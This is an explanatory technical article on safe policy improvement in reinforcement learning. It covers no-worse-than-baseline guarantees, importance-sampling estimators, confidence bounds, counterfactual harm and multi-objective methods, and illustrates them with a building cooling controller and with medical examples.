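# No-worse-than-baseline guarantees in reinforcement learning and control

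## What the guarantee says and the concepts it needs

A no-worse-than-baseline guarantee is an assurance that a new decision-making policy will perform at least as well as the current one, within a stated tolerance and with a stated probability. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards to make sequences of decisions, mostly study it under the name safe policy improvement. Control engineers have their own versions for machinery that is already running. Demand for these guarantees comes largely from the people who must approve a change. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, observe that managers in companies and hospitals rarely let an untested policy run without some assurance of how it compares with the current one. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*,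 gives the example of an algorithm that uses past records to propose a new treatment policy for a sometimes fatal disease. Thomas counts the new policy as safe only if it is, with high confidence, at least as good as what doctors do now.

For example, suppose a large building's cooling plant runs on fixed rules. Each day's operation is scored between 0 and 1 on a combination of electricity use and occupant comfort, and the rule-based controller averages 0.70. An engineer trains a replacement. The owner will accept it if it averages at least 0.68, which is 0.02 below the old controller, and will tolerate a 5% chance that the training procedure produces a controller that averages less than that. The 0.02 is the slack, written ζ, and the 5% is the failure probability, written δ.

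Replacements of this kind have run in real buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, with energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The old and new controllers alternated daily, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, and the analysts discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only periods with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reported savings of up to 28% over a reactive rule-based method for nine university buildings in Australia. These figures estimate average savings, and a live trial produces its estimate only after occupants have lived with the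 new controller, whereas an owner wants the guarantee beforehand.

### States, actions and returns

A state describes the situation in which the controller has to decide: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the number of people in the building, and the chillers now running. An action is one of the controller's available choices, such as lowering a temperature setpoint by a degree. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A fixed rule is a policy that assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state. After each action, the plant moves to a new state and the controller receives a numerical reward. The return is the total reward over an episode, here one day, and a policy's performance is its expected return. With 24 hourly rewards between 0 and 1/24, the return is the building's daily score.

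Most of the proofs model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.95 a reward 20 steps away has about 36% of the weight of an immediate one. Problems without a natural end need γ below 1 to keep the return finite, while a one-day episode can use γ = 1. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A cooling model that leaves out the heat stored in the concrete violates this assumption, because two afternoons that look identical can then develop differently. Thomas works with a wider class of models, in which the controller sees only part of the state, because engineers so often force real problems into the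 Markov form.

The baseline policy is the one that the new policy must not perform worse than, and the behaviour policy is the one that generated the logs. They are often the same policy, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) includes this in its definition of the problem. But they can differ, as in one of Thomas's simulations of online advertising, where the current policy produced 90% of the logged data and a policy that chose between two groups of advertisements with equal probability produced the other 10%. Thomas describes this practice as common in the industry.

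Methods also differ in what they must know about the baseline. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) requires the baseline's action probabilities, while some earlier methods need only the baseline's performance. If the probabilities are unknown, an engineer can estimate them from the logs (*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

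### The guarantee

In symbols, the requirement is

Pr[ performance(new) ≥ performance(baseline) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

For the building, this means the new controller's true average is at least 0.68 with probability at least 0.95. The inequality appears throughout the literature with small variations, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models.

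The probability is over the data. If the engineer collected new logs 1,000 times, with different weather and different crowds, and ran the same training procedure on each set, the guarantee would allow about 50 of the resulting controllers to have a true average below 0.68. Once trained, a controller has a fixed average that either reaches 0.68 or does not, and Thomas warns against applying the 95% to that one controller. The 5% also does not describe bad days, because the 0.68 threshold applies to the controller's average. A controller that averages 0.70 can score 0.50 in a heatwave and still meet the threshold, while one that averages 0.67 misses it even if no single day looks alarming.

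*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports this kind of repetition on synthetic data. Its procedure adopts a new policy only if it can certify an improvement and otherwise keeps the baseline. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, it kept the rate of false certifications at or below 5%. With 500 observations or fewer, its caution made it perform worse than a method that simply maximised estimated value.

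Thomas's algorithms likewise return "No Solution Found" when the logs do not support a change, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. If a procedure proposes nothing on 900 of 1,000 sets of logs, and half of the 100 controllers it does propose fall below 0.68, only 50 runs in 1,000 have gone wrong. The procedure satisfies the guarantee, but an owner who receives a proposal has a 50% chance of getting a bad controller. Thomas gives an extreme example in which no policy can reach the target, so every proposal is bad.

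Laroche and colleagues instead hold the logs fixed and take the probability over possible models of the environment, weighted by a Bayesian posterior given those logs. Their 95% is a degree of belief about this building given this log, whereas Thomas's is a frequency over logs that the engineer might have drawn. Unlike Thomas's, the Bayesian reading lets the owner say that the controller in hand is probably good enough, but that conclusion depends on the prior beliefs behind the posterior.

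### Why a perfect model would make the task easy

With an exact model of the building, the engineer could improve on the baseline with no risk of doing worse on average. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s onward under the baseline, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once in state s and following the baseline from then on. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the baseline's probability of choosing each one. Suppose a new policy π′ acts greedily, meaning that it chooses the action with the largest Q(s, a) in every state. By the policy improvement theorem, the expected return of π′ is at least as high as the baseline's from every state.

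The proof is short. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so

V(s) ≤ Q(s, π′(s)) = E[r₀ + γV(s₁)],

where r₀ is the reward for the greedy action and s₁ is the state that follows. The same inequality holds at s₁, and substituting it gives

V(s) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂)].

With each further substitution, π′ makes one more decision before the baseline takes over. After k substitutions, the baseline's remaining contribution is multiplied by γᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows if γ is below 1. In a one-day episode, the contribution is zero once the day ends. The right side then becomes the expected return of π′, so the guarantee holds with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.

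Real logs provide only estimates of Q, and the greedy step favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose the baseline's action in some state is worth exactly 0.70 and ten alternatives are each worth 0.66. If each alternative's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.05, any one of them has about a 21% chance of appearing better than 0.70, and there is about a 91% chance that at least one of the ten will. The greedy policy then loses 0.04 in that state.

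The same problem affects whole models. Petrik and colleagues point out that a policy computed as if an estimated model were exact is not guaranteed to match the baseline. They show that it falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the model's largest error, where R is the largest reward and the error is the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true transition probabilities. With γ = 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1, and an error of 0.1, the bound is 76. No two policies in such a problem can differ by more than 40, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

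### Importance weights and distances between policies

An engineer can reweight old logs to estimate how a policy that has never run would perform. In a simplified version of the plant, the only decision is whether to lower the setpoint or hold it each morning. The controller that produced the logs, called the behaviour policy, lowers it with probability 0.2 and holds it with 0.8. The new policy would lower it with probability 0.6 and hold it with 0.4. The importance weight of a logged action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, so lowering has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3 and holding has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

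Suppose 100 logged days contain 20 with a lowered setpoint, averaging 0.80, and 80 with a held one, averaging 0.675. Their plain average is the baseline's 0.70. The weighted average is

(20 × 3 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.5 × 0.675) / 100 = 0.75,

which is the estimate for the new policy. Over all the logs that chance might have produced, such estimates average out to the true performance, provided the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action that the new policy might take. A single log can mislead. Had it contained 16 lowered days instead of 20, an ordinary fluctuation, the same daily averages would have produced an estimate of 0.67, below what the owner requires. When an episode contains several decisions their weights multiply, and the swings become much larger.

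Two measures summarise how far apart the policies are in a given state. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, here (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. With one decision a day and scores between 0 and 1, a policy within total variation 0.02 of the baseline can change the expected score by at most 0.02 in either direction. Any such policy would therefore satisfy the owner, who would not need to check the logs.

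The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, averaged under the policy in the numerator. The order of the policies matters. The divergence of the new policy from the logged one is 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 0.5, or about 0.38, while the reverse is about 0.33. The first is infinite if the new policy uses an action that the logged policy never takes, whereas total variation can never exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In this example, the divergence of 0.38 gives an upper bound of 0.44, and the actual total variation is 0.4.

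### What a comparison gains and what it inherits

An absolute standard for the building would require someone to specify how cool each room must be, how much electricity is too much, and which matters more on days when the cooling plant cannot satisfy both. The comparative requirement needs only a score and an existing controller that the owner accepts. Its target is also certain to be attainable, since the existing controller attains it.

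Comparing two controllers can also require less knowledge of the world. Suppose two models of the building are consistent with the logs. In the milder model, the new controller averages 0.77 and the old one 0.74. In the hotter model, they average 0.69 and 0.66. The new controller is better by 0.03 whichever model is right, but a test that compares its worst case, 0.69, with the old controller's best case, 0.74, would reject it. Petrik and colleagues therefore compare both policies within the same model. They note that under the cruder test, even the baseline can fail when compared with itself.

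A replacement controller can, however, meet the guarantee and still have the baseline's faults. If the old controller leaves the top floor stuffy every Monday, a replacement that does the same will pass. So will one that shifts the discomfort to a room without a thermometer, because the guarantee covers only the score. Thomas treats this as a separate safety problem and recalls Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a machine may do what its owner asked for instead of what the owner should have asked for. In 2015 Thomas knew of no specific remedy beyond adjusting the reward by trial and error.

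### Three situations

How an engineer can deal with estimation error depends on access to the running system. An engineer with only a fixed set of logs cannot experiment before the new controller takes over. Laroche and colleagues consider software that runs on many devices and is slow to patch, and crop or clinical decisions whose outcomes take years to appear. In this setting, the guarantee applies to the policy that the procedure delivers.

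A controller that learns while in use gathers its own data, and the building's occupants live with the results of each experiment. In this setting, the requirement usually applies to accumulated reward. At every date, the building's total so far must not fall far below what the old controller would have earned by then, so a controller that does very badly in its first month violates the requirement even if its final policy is good.

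In a live system with a fallback, the old controller stays connected so that it can take over again. The new controller may act only while that handover would still work, since switching back after the chillers have tripped, for example, does little to help that afternoon. The engineer therefore has to show that the old controller can recover from any state the new one puts the system in.

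## Choosing what is compared, and by how much

An engineer could make several promises about a replacement controller, including one about the building's average score. Each compares something different with the baseline, so different things can still go wrong even when the promise is kept.

| What is compared | Requirement in the building | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average return of the final policy | The finished controller's true daily average is at least 0.68 | Bad days, and losses during any training on site |
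| Cumulative reward during learning | On every date, the total so far is at least an agreed share of what the old controller would have earned | A very bad day after a run of good ones |
| Each episode | The policy in use on any given day has an expected score of at least 0.68 | An unlucky day |
| Every individual trajectory | No day's actual course breaks a stated limit on temperature or cost | Anything that the limit leaves out |
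| Each affected person | Nobody does worse than they would have done under the old controller | Little, but the claim is rarely possible to check |

The cumulative requirement is looser than the daily one. If the baseline averages 0.70 a day, a learning controller that scores 0.71 a day for thirty days is 0.30 ahead. It could then run a one-day experiment with an expected score of 0.50, which the daily requirement forbids, and still have a higher expected total than the baseline.

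The 0.68 threshold can't serve as a guarantee for every trajectory. If the old controller's daily scores are roughly normal with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the old controller falls below 0.68 on about 42% of days. Engineers who want a guarantee for every run therefore set a limit on cost or temperature and prove that no disturbance of a stated size can cause a violation, which they can't do with averages from logs.

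### People who lose when the average rises

Suppose the new controller raises the comfort score of 60% of occupants by 0.1 and lowers the score of the other 40% by 0.1. The mean rises by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The controller therefore meets a requirement that average comfort not fall below the baseline, even with no slack allowed, although 40% of occupants are worse off.

A person suffers counterfactual harm when their outcome is worse than it would have been under the baseline action. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points over no treatment, but half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills, or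 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Treatment 1 therefore has a benefit of 30 points and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility always equals benefit minus harm, so comparing averages gives only the net figure.

The amount of harm depends on the baseline. If a hospital already uses treatment 1 and switches to treatment 2, and patients' responses to the two are independent, then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of patients die who would have lived under treatment 1, even though average survival stays the same.

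### Why data on averages cannot settle the matter

No trial, however large, could confirm that 16%, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out exactly what can be learned from such data when each outcome is either good or bad. In a group of similar people, let p₀ be the share with a good outcome under the baseline and p₁ the share under the new policy. The share made worse off by the change is at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁, because anyone made worse off must have a good outcome under the baseline and a bad one under the new policy. Kallus proved that every value between these limits is consistent with the data. The data determine a single value only if, within each group that the change affects, the outcome is certain under one of the two policies.

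Suppose half the occupants are comfortable on a typical afternoon under each controller. The share who would lose comfort in a switch from one to the other could be anywhere from zero to 50%. It would be 25% if comfort under one controller were independent of comfort under the other.

Dividing people into groups narrows the range of how many could be worse off. If the share of comfortable occupants falls from 90% to 10% on the lower floors and rises from 10% to 90% on equally populated upper floors, the overall average is unchanged, but between 40% and 50% of all occupants are worse off. If the lower floors instead stay at 90% and the upper floors at 10%, at most 10% are worse off. A building manager can even treat each occupant as a group by alternating the controllers over many days and recording each person's average comfort under both. This identifies the people who are worse off on average,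 provided one day's cooling has little effect on the next. A surgeon cannot make the same comparison, because a patient cannot alternate between having had an operation and not having had it.

To go from a range to a single number, an analyst has to assume how a person's outcomes under the two actions relate. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. They also assume that the logs record everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. With their Gaussian copula, the harm rate, meaning the probability that the new action gives a person a worse outcome than the reference action, is

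harm rate = Φ( (r₀ − r₁) / √(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r₀ and r₁ are the average outcomes under the reference and new actions, σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between one person's two outcomes. Suppose the averages are 0.70 and 0.72 and both standard deviations are 0.05. With ρ = 0, the harm rate is 39%. With ρ = 0.9 it is 19%, and with ρ = 1 everyone gains exactly 0.02 and the harm rate is zero. All three are consistent with the same logs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot determine ρ, and they recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range.

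Their method first estimates the harm rate for every logged decision and subtracts it, multiplied by a penalty β, from the recorded outcome. It then runs an ordinary offline learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes. In an illustration with four patients and two decisions each, surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of cases. Replacing the second operation with medication lowers the total to 29 and harms patients in a quarter of cases.

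Li and colleagues also tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one of four drug combinations as the fixed reference action. With β = 5 and a correlation of ρ = 0, the estimated harm rate was 8.1%, down from 26.8% for the unpenalised policy, and the estimated outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.11. The treatment decisions in the records scored 3.35, with a harm rate of 38.3%. The harm rate reported for the unpenalised policy is the same at all three values of ρ they tried, although the formula would normally make it vary, so the results are only weak evidence that the choice of ρ matters little.

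Their theorem on harm is also weaker than a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee. It bounds the gap between the learned policy's harm and that of the policy that is best under the penalised score. If that best policy harms 8% of patients, the learned policy may harm about 8% too, and the user learns how much harm a given β leads to only after choosing it. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, instead set a limit on harm in advance. They look for the change to a baseline policy that most improves overall welfare while keeping the worst-case probability or expected size of individual harm below that limit. Under conditions they derive, the best change is to rank patient groups by a priority score and move each chosen group directly to the treatment with the best average outcome for that group. They applied the approach to I-SPY2, a breast cancer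 trial that tests several drugs, and found that counting harm can change which combinations of treatment and patient group deserve lower priority in further testing.

### Building harm into the objective

Richens and colleagues prove that a reward penalising harmful-looking outcomes cannot, in general, replace a causal model. Their theorem assumes that the user cares enough about outcomes that no action is preferable regardless of its result. For any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the observed outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even after retraining. Needlessly harmful means that another action offers at least the same expected utility with less harm. The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is in practice. Their remedy, which subtracts a multiple of the counterfactual harm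 from the utility, avoids the problem in every environment but needs a correct causal model of each one.

Their experiment suggests that harm can be avoided with little loss of average effect. They took a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to randomised trial data, and measured harm relative to a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a heavy penalty on harm, the chosen dose fell to 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a nearby dose had 2% less average effect and 90% less expected harm. These harm figures come from the fitted model, including its assumptions about how one patient's responses to different doses are related.

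A simulator can replay the same random events under a different action, so the outcomes of the two actions can be compared directly. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses this to train vehicles against a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible. From each state the learner visits, the method simulates the default policy for a few steps under the same noise and estimates what would happen after that. It penalises the learner only for violations that the default policy would have avoided or made less severe. A learner that starts too close to a wall to stop is therefore not penalised simply for hitting it.

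They compared this with a constraint on averages, under which the learner's expected violation must not exceed the default's. This constraint has the same weakness as in the example of the building's occupants, since a learner may crash where braking would have saved it if it does better elsewhere. When the task was to park a tractor with a trailer, vehicles trained on the average constraint caused harm in 23% of runs, against 11% for those trained on the counterfactual one. For a small rover in a corridor with uncertain grip, the best counterfactual version caused harm in 2% of runs and the best average version in 4%. The extra simulation added 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the tractor's. The counterfactual constraint allowed no harm at all, so the tractor's 11% shows that training a policy towards a requirement does not guarantee that the policy meets it.

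### Several objectives at once

A single score can also hide a loss in one of its components. Suppose the owner scores electricity and comfort separately, and a new controller gains 0.10 on electricity while losing 0.06 on comfort. The sum has risen by 0.04, so a guarantee on the sum is satisfied. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, require the guarantee for every objective at once:

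Pr[ for every objective k, performanceₖ(new) − performanceₖ(baseline) > −ζ, given the data ] > 1 − δ.

With a slack of 0.02, the comfort loss now rules the controller out. The user still supplies weights, which determine what the algorithm tries to improve. If the user chooses them badly, the per-objective requirement limits how much worse each objective can get.

The method extends SPIBB, an algorithm by Laroche and colleagues that stays close to the baseline where data are scarce. Satija and colleagues also require the new policy's choice in every state to be at least as good as the baseline's on each objective, according to the model estimated from the logs. This excludes a policy that gives up some comfort at noon and recovers it by evening. Extra objectives require little more data. In a problem with 100 states and four actions, going from one objective to ten widens the error bounds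 on the rewards by about 11%.

The provable slack, εv/(1 − γ), is much larger than an owner would accept. Here ε limits the deviation from the baseline and v is the largest possible value of a state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, v can be 100, so ε = 0.1 gives a permitted shortfall of 1,000. Since the values of two policies in such a problem can differ by at most 200, the bound guarantees nothing there, and the case for the method depends on its experiments.

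Satija and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds in which an agent must reach a goal quickly and stay out of pits. They counted a failure whenever the new policy did worse than the baseline on either objective. An algorithm that maximised the weighted sum failed often, however much data it had. Adding the per-state condition alone still left many failures on small datasets. With ε well tuned, the full method kept failures below the permitted 10% at every dataset size from 10 to 2,000 episodes.

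They then used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients to learn treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had rarely given. With all the weight on survival, the weighted-sum algorithm raised the estimated survival score from the doctors' 64.8 to 97.7, but it also raised the penalty for rare treatments from 13.6 to 27.6. The new method had a survival score of 66.1 and a penalty of 13.4.

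The larger gain is hard to believe. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors most often gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A conventional algorithm trained only on survival recommended them in 562 of those states, while a version of the new method that weighted both objectives equally recommended them in 93. All the survival scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that the policies are ready for patients.

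### How much slack, and measured from where

Medical researchers choose a similar tolerance when they test a drug that is cheaper or gentler than the established one. In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether the new drug is worse by less than a margin, which they fix before seeing the results. The margin should be no larger than the loss that patients would accept in exchange for the new drug's other advantages. It must also be well below the established drug's advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a useless drug could pass. A common rule is that the new drug must preserve at least half of that advantage.

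The same reasoning applies to the building. If it would score 0.60 with its setpoints left alone, the old controller adds 0.10, and preserving at least half of that limits the slack to 0.05. The owner's slack of 0.02 preserves 80%. But five successive replacements that each lose 0.02 would bring the building back to 0.60, so the owner should keep comparing replacements with the original controller. The owner also has to fix the slack in advance, because an engineer who sees an estimate of 0.67 and then decides that 0.03 is tolerable can no longer claim a 5% failure probability.

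Using a single slack value for several objectives makes sense only if the objectives share a scale. Satija and colleagues use the same ζ for every objective, so a user who measures survival out of 100 and comfort out of 1 has to rescale them first.

The claim also depends on how precisely the baseline's performance is known. If the 0.70 is an average over 100 independent logged days with a daily standard deviation of 0.1, its standard error is 0.01, half the slack. An engineer can account for this by replacing 0.70 with an upper confidence limit, which is about 0.72 if the 5% failure probability is split equally between the baseline and the new controller. Subtracting the slack gives 0.70, so the new controller must now demonstrate 0.70 instead of 0.68, because the allowance for uncertainty about the baseline cancels the slack.

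That calculation treats the average as normally distributed. Satija and colleagues mention that Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of the scores, can bound the error in the baseline's estimated value. Applied to 100 daily scores between 0 and 1, it would raise the requirement to about 0.82. In the version of their method that reweights logged episodes, they use the baseline's observed average as the threshold without allowing for this error.

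Sometimes the baseline's quality is only assumed. If the 0.70 comes from the controller's design documents and the true average is 0.75, a replacement at 0.68 loses 0.07 while appearing to lose 0.02. Vaskov and colleagues assumed that a hand-designed braking policy was a suitable standard, but when they checked, they found starting positions from which the trained vehicles avoided collisions and the braking policy did not. Petrik and colleagues avoid relying on a separate baseline figure by comparing the baseline and its replacement within the same model.

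## Testing a candidate policy on logged data

With the threshold settled, the engineer has to show from existing logs that a controller that has never run would reach it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed a procedure that works with almost any way of training the controller, because its guarantee comes entirely from a final test. With 1,250 logged days from the cooling plant, it runs as follows:

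1. The engineer puts one fifth of the days, 250, into a training set and keeps the other 1,000 as a test set.
2. A search of the training set produces a single candidate controller.
3. The engineer uses the test set to compute a 95% lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. If the bound is at least 0.68, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old controller stays in place.

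Thomas and colleagues recommend a search that uses the training days to predict, for each policy, the lower bound that the 1,000 test days would give. It picks the policy with the highest estimated performance among those whose predicted bound clears the threshold. If no predicted bound clears the threshold, it picks the policy whose bound comes closest.

With few training days, such a search tends to find a policy that scored well on those days by luck and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the candidate with the baseline. In an equal mix, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 ends up with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training set and checks the result on the rest.

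### Why only one candidate takes the test

Suppose the engineer tests two candidates on the same 1,000 days, and both have true averages below 0.68. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineer installs whichever one passes, the chance of installing a bad policy can reach 10%. With 20 bad candidates and independent errors, it could reach 64%. A search through policy space compares far more than 20 candidates, so Thomas and colleagues keep the test days out of the search and test only one policy on them.

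An engineer can test a short list of candidates by dividing the failure probability among them. If the total is 5%, each of 20 candidates gets 0.25%. If the estimates are roughly normal, this makes every bound 1.7 times as wide, and restoring the original width takes 2.9 times as much data. *StepCOPS* (2026), which selects among language-model policies, divides the failure probability this way but bounds a low quantile of the results instead of their average. It also requires the engineer to fix the candidates, the scoring and all preprocessing before looking at the test data, and to split the data by whole episodes. In the building, all hours from the same day would then go into the same set. Repeating the whole procedure every month also accumulates error, much as testing more candidates does.

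### Three ways to compute the bound

All three bounds in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* start from importance-weighted returns. For each test day, the engineer multiplies the day's score by the product of its 24 hourly importance weights. The average of these weighted scores estimates the candidate's performance. If the candidate might take actions that could never have appeared in the logs, the average tends to be too low, because scores are never negative. The lower bound is still valid but may be too low to be useful. If a plant has always run on fixed rules, the engineer therefore has to add some randomness to its choices before its logs can support this kind of test.

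Occasional very large weights make the average hard to bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, dealt with them by truncation, replacing every weighted return above a cutoff c with c itself. Truncation can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

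performance ≥ Ȳ − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n truncated returns. The engineer uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and computes the bound from the rest.

One test of the truncated bound used the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each episode had 20 steps. Over 100,000 episodes, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on that largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity between 0 and 1. The truncated bound was 0.154.

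The other two bounds are tighter because they assume more. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, which becomes reasonable with enough data. The bootstrap draws 2,000 artificial datasets from the logged days, with replacement, and takes the bound from the spread of their averages after correcting for skew. It assumes the logged days represent everything that could have happened, so if the logs contain no heavily weighted day, neither will the artificial datasets.

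Thomas and colleagues compared the error rates on simulated data from a skewed distribution, with 100,000 trials at each sample size and a permitted error rate of 5%.

| Bound | Assumptions | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated concentration inequality | Independent episodes, no negative returns | Zero |
| t-test | Also that the average is approximately normal | Below 5% in small samples, approaching 5% by 2,000 |
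| Bootstrap | Also that the sample represents the full distribution | About 5% at all sizes from 20 to 2,000 |

Thomas repeated the experiment with a million trials and samples as small as five, and found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. The t-test is cautious here because a lucky draw of large values raises the estimated standard deviation along with the average, and the larger standard deviation pulls the bound back down.

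Some real importance weights are much more extreme than the values in the simulation. The largest of 100,000 draws from the simulated distribution would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas the largest value in the mountain-car data was about 1,650 times the mean. The accuracy of the t-test and bootstrap in the simulation is therefore weak evidence about how they behave when two policies differ substantially over many steps.

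### Results in three simulated problems

Thomas and colleagues tested the full procedure on a 4 × 4 grid, the mountain car and an online advertising simulator built from a large company's data. In each, they set the required level to an estimate of the initial policy's performance and allowed a 5% failure probability.

On the mountain car task, the procedure using the concentration inequality never changed the policy when it had 50 episodes. It found improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when it mixed the candidate policy with the baseline. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

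They also ran an incremental version, which collects new data with the best policy accepted so far and then searches again. With the bootstrap, it could certify improvements from as few as 50 episodes. After 200 mountain-car episodes, using the t-test or the bootstrap, it reached average returns between 0.70 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single search on the same amount of data reached about 0.6. The engineer can learn more about still better policies from data collected with a better policy. In the grid experiment, conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm with a theory of steady improvement, would not have made even one change within the 1,400 episodes.

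The procedure wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of mountain-car tests and never in the other two problems. However, the advertising results come from only ten runs, too few to check a 5% error rate with any precision. The incremental version also reused old test data, so its exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy, even with the concentration inequality.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* reports a case that needed more data. The new advertising policy came from an ordinary learning algorithm, and each episode had 20 decisions. The new policy's true performance was 0.086 clicks per visitor, 12% better than the existing policy's 0.0765. With 2 million episodes, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077, barely above the existing policy. With 5 million, it was 0.0803, enough to certify a 5% gain. The website could collect this much data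 within weeks because it had several hundred thousand visitors a day, whereas a building produces only one episode a day.

### Why 24 decisions a day are expensive

Suppose the old cooling controller chooses each hour between two settings with equal probability, and the new one chooses one of them with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.45. The hourly ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9. A day on which every choice was the favoured one has weight 1.1²⁴, or about 10. Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower bound below the estimate by

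10 × √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.39

after 1,000 test days. An estimate of 0.75 would produce a lower bound of 0.36, far short of the required 0.68. Reducing this half-width to 0.02 takes about 374,000 days, or more than a thousand years.

The largest weight is the largest hourly ratio raised to the power of the number of decisions, and the amount of data needed grows with the square of that weight. If the controllers made a decision every half hour with the same ratios, the largest weight would be 97 and the test would need about 35 million days of data. Limiting the ratios to 1.01 would reduce the data needed for 24 decisions to about 6,000 days, but would also leave the new controller little room to be better.

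Most of the 374,000 days are needed only to allow for large weights that hardly ever occur. A weight of 10 requires the favoured setting in all 24 hours, which happens on about one day in 17 million. If daily scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to the weights, the weighted scores have a standard deviation of only 0.38, so the truncated bound needs about 5,000 days and a normal approximation needs about 980.

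These savings depend on how similar the two controllers are. In the earlier setpoint example, the old controller lowered the setpoint with probability 0.2 and the new one with 0.6. If they made that choice every hour, the average squared weight would double with each decision and reach about 17 million by the end of the day. Even the normal approximation would then require tens of billions of days of data.

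### Estimators with less variance

Per-decision importance sampling removes some of the noise without adding bias. It weights each hour's reward only by the ratios up to that hour, because later actions cannot change an earlier reward. With hourly rewards of at most 1/24, the largest possible weighted score for a day drops from about 10 to about 4. The number of days Hoeffding's inequality requires falls to 62,000, but it still grows exponentially with the number of hourly decisions.

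Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of days. In the setpoint example, a log with 16 lowered days instead of the expected 20 moved the ordinary estimate from 0.75 to 0.67. The weights in that log sum to 90, so the weighted estimate is 0.74. But the weighted estimator is biased when data are scarce. With a single logged day, it equals that day's score whatever the new policy would have done, so it estimates the performance of the policy that produced the log.

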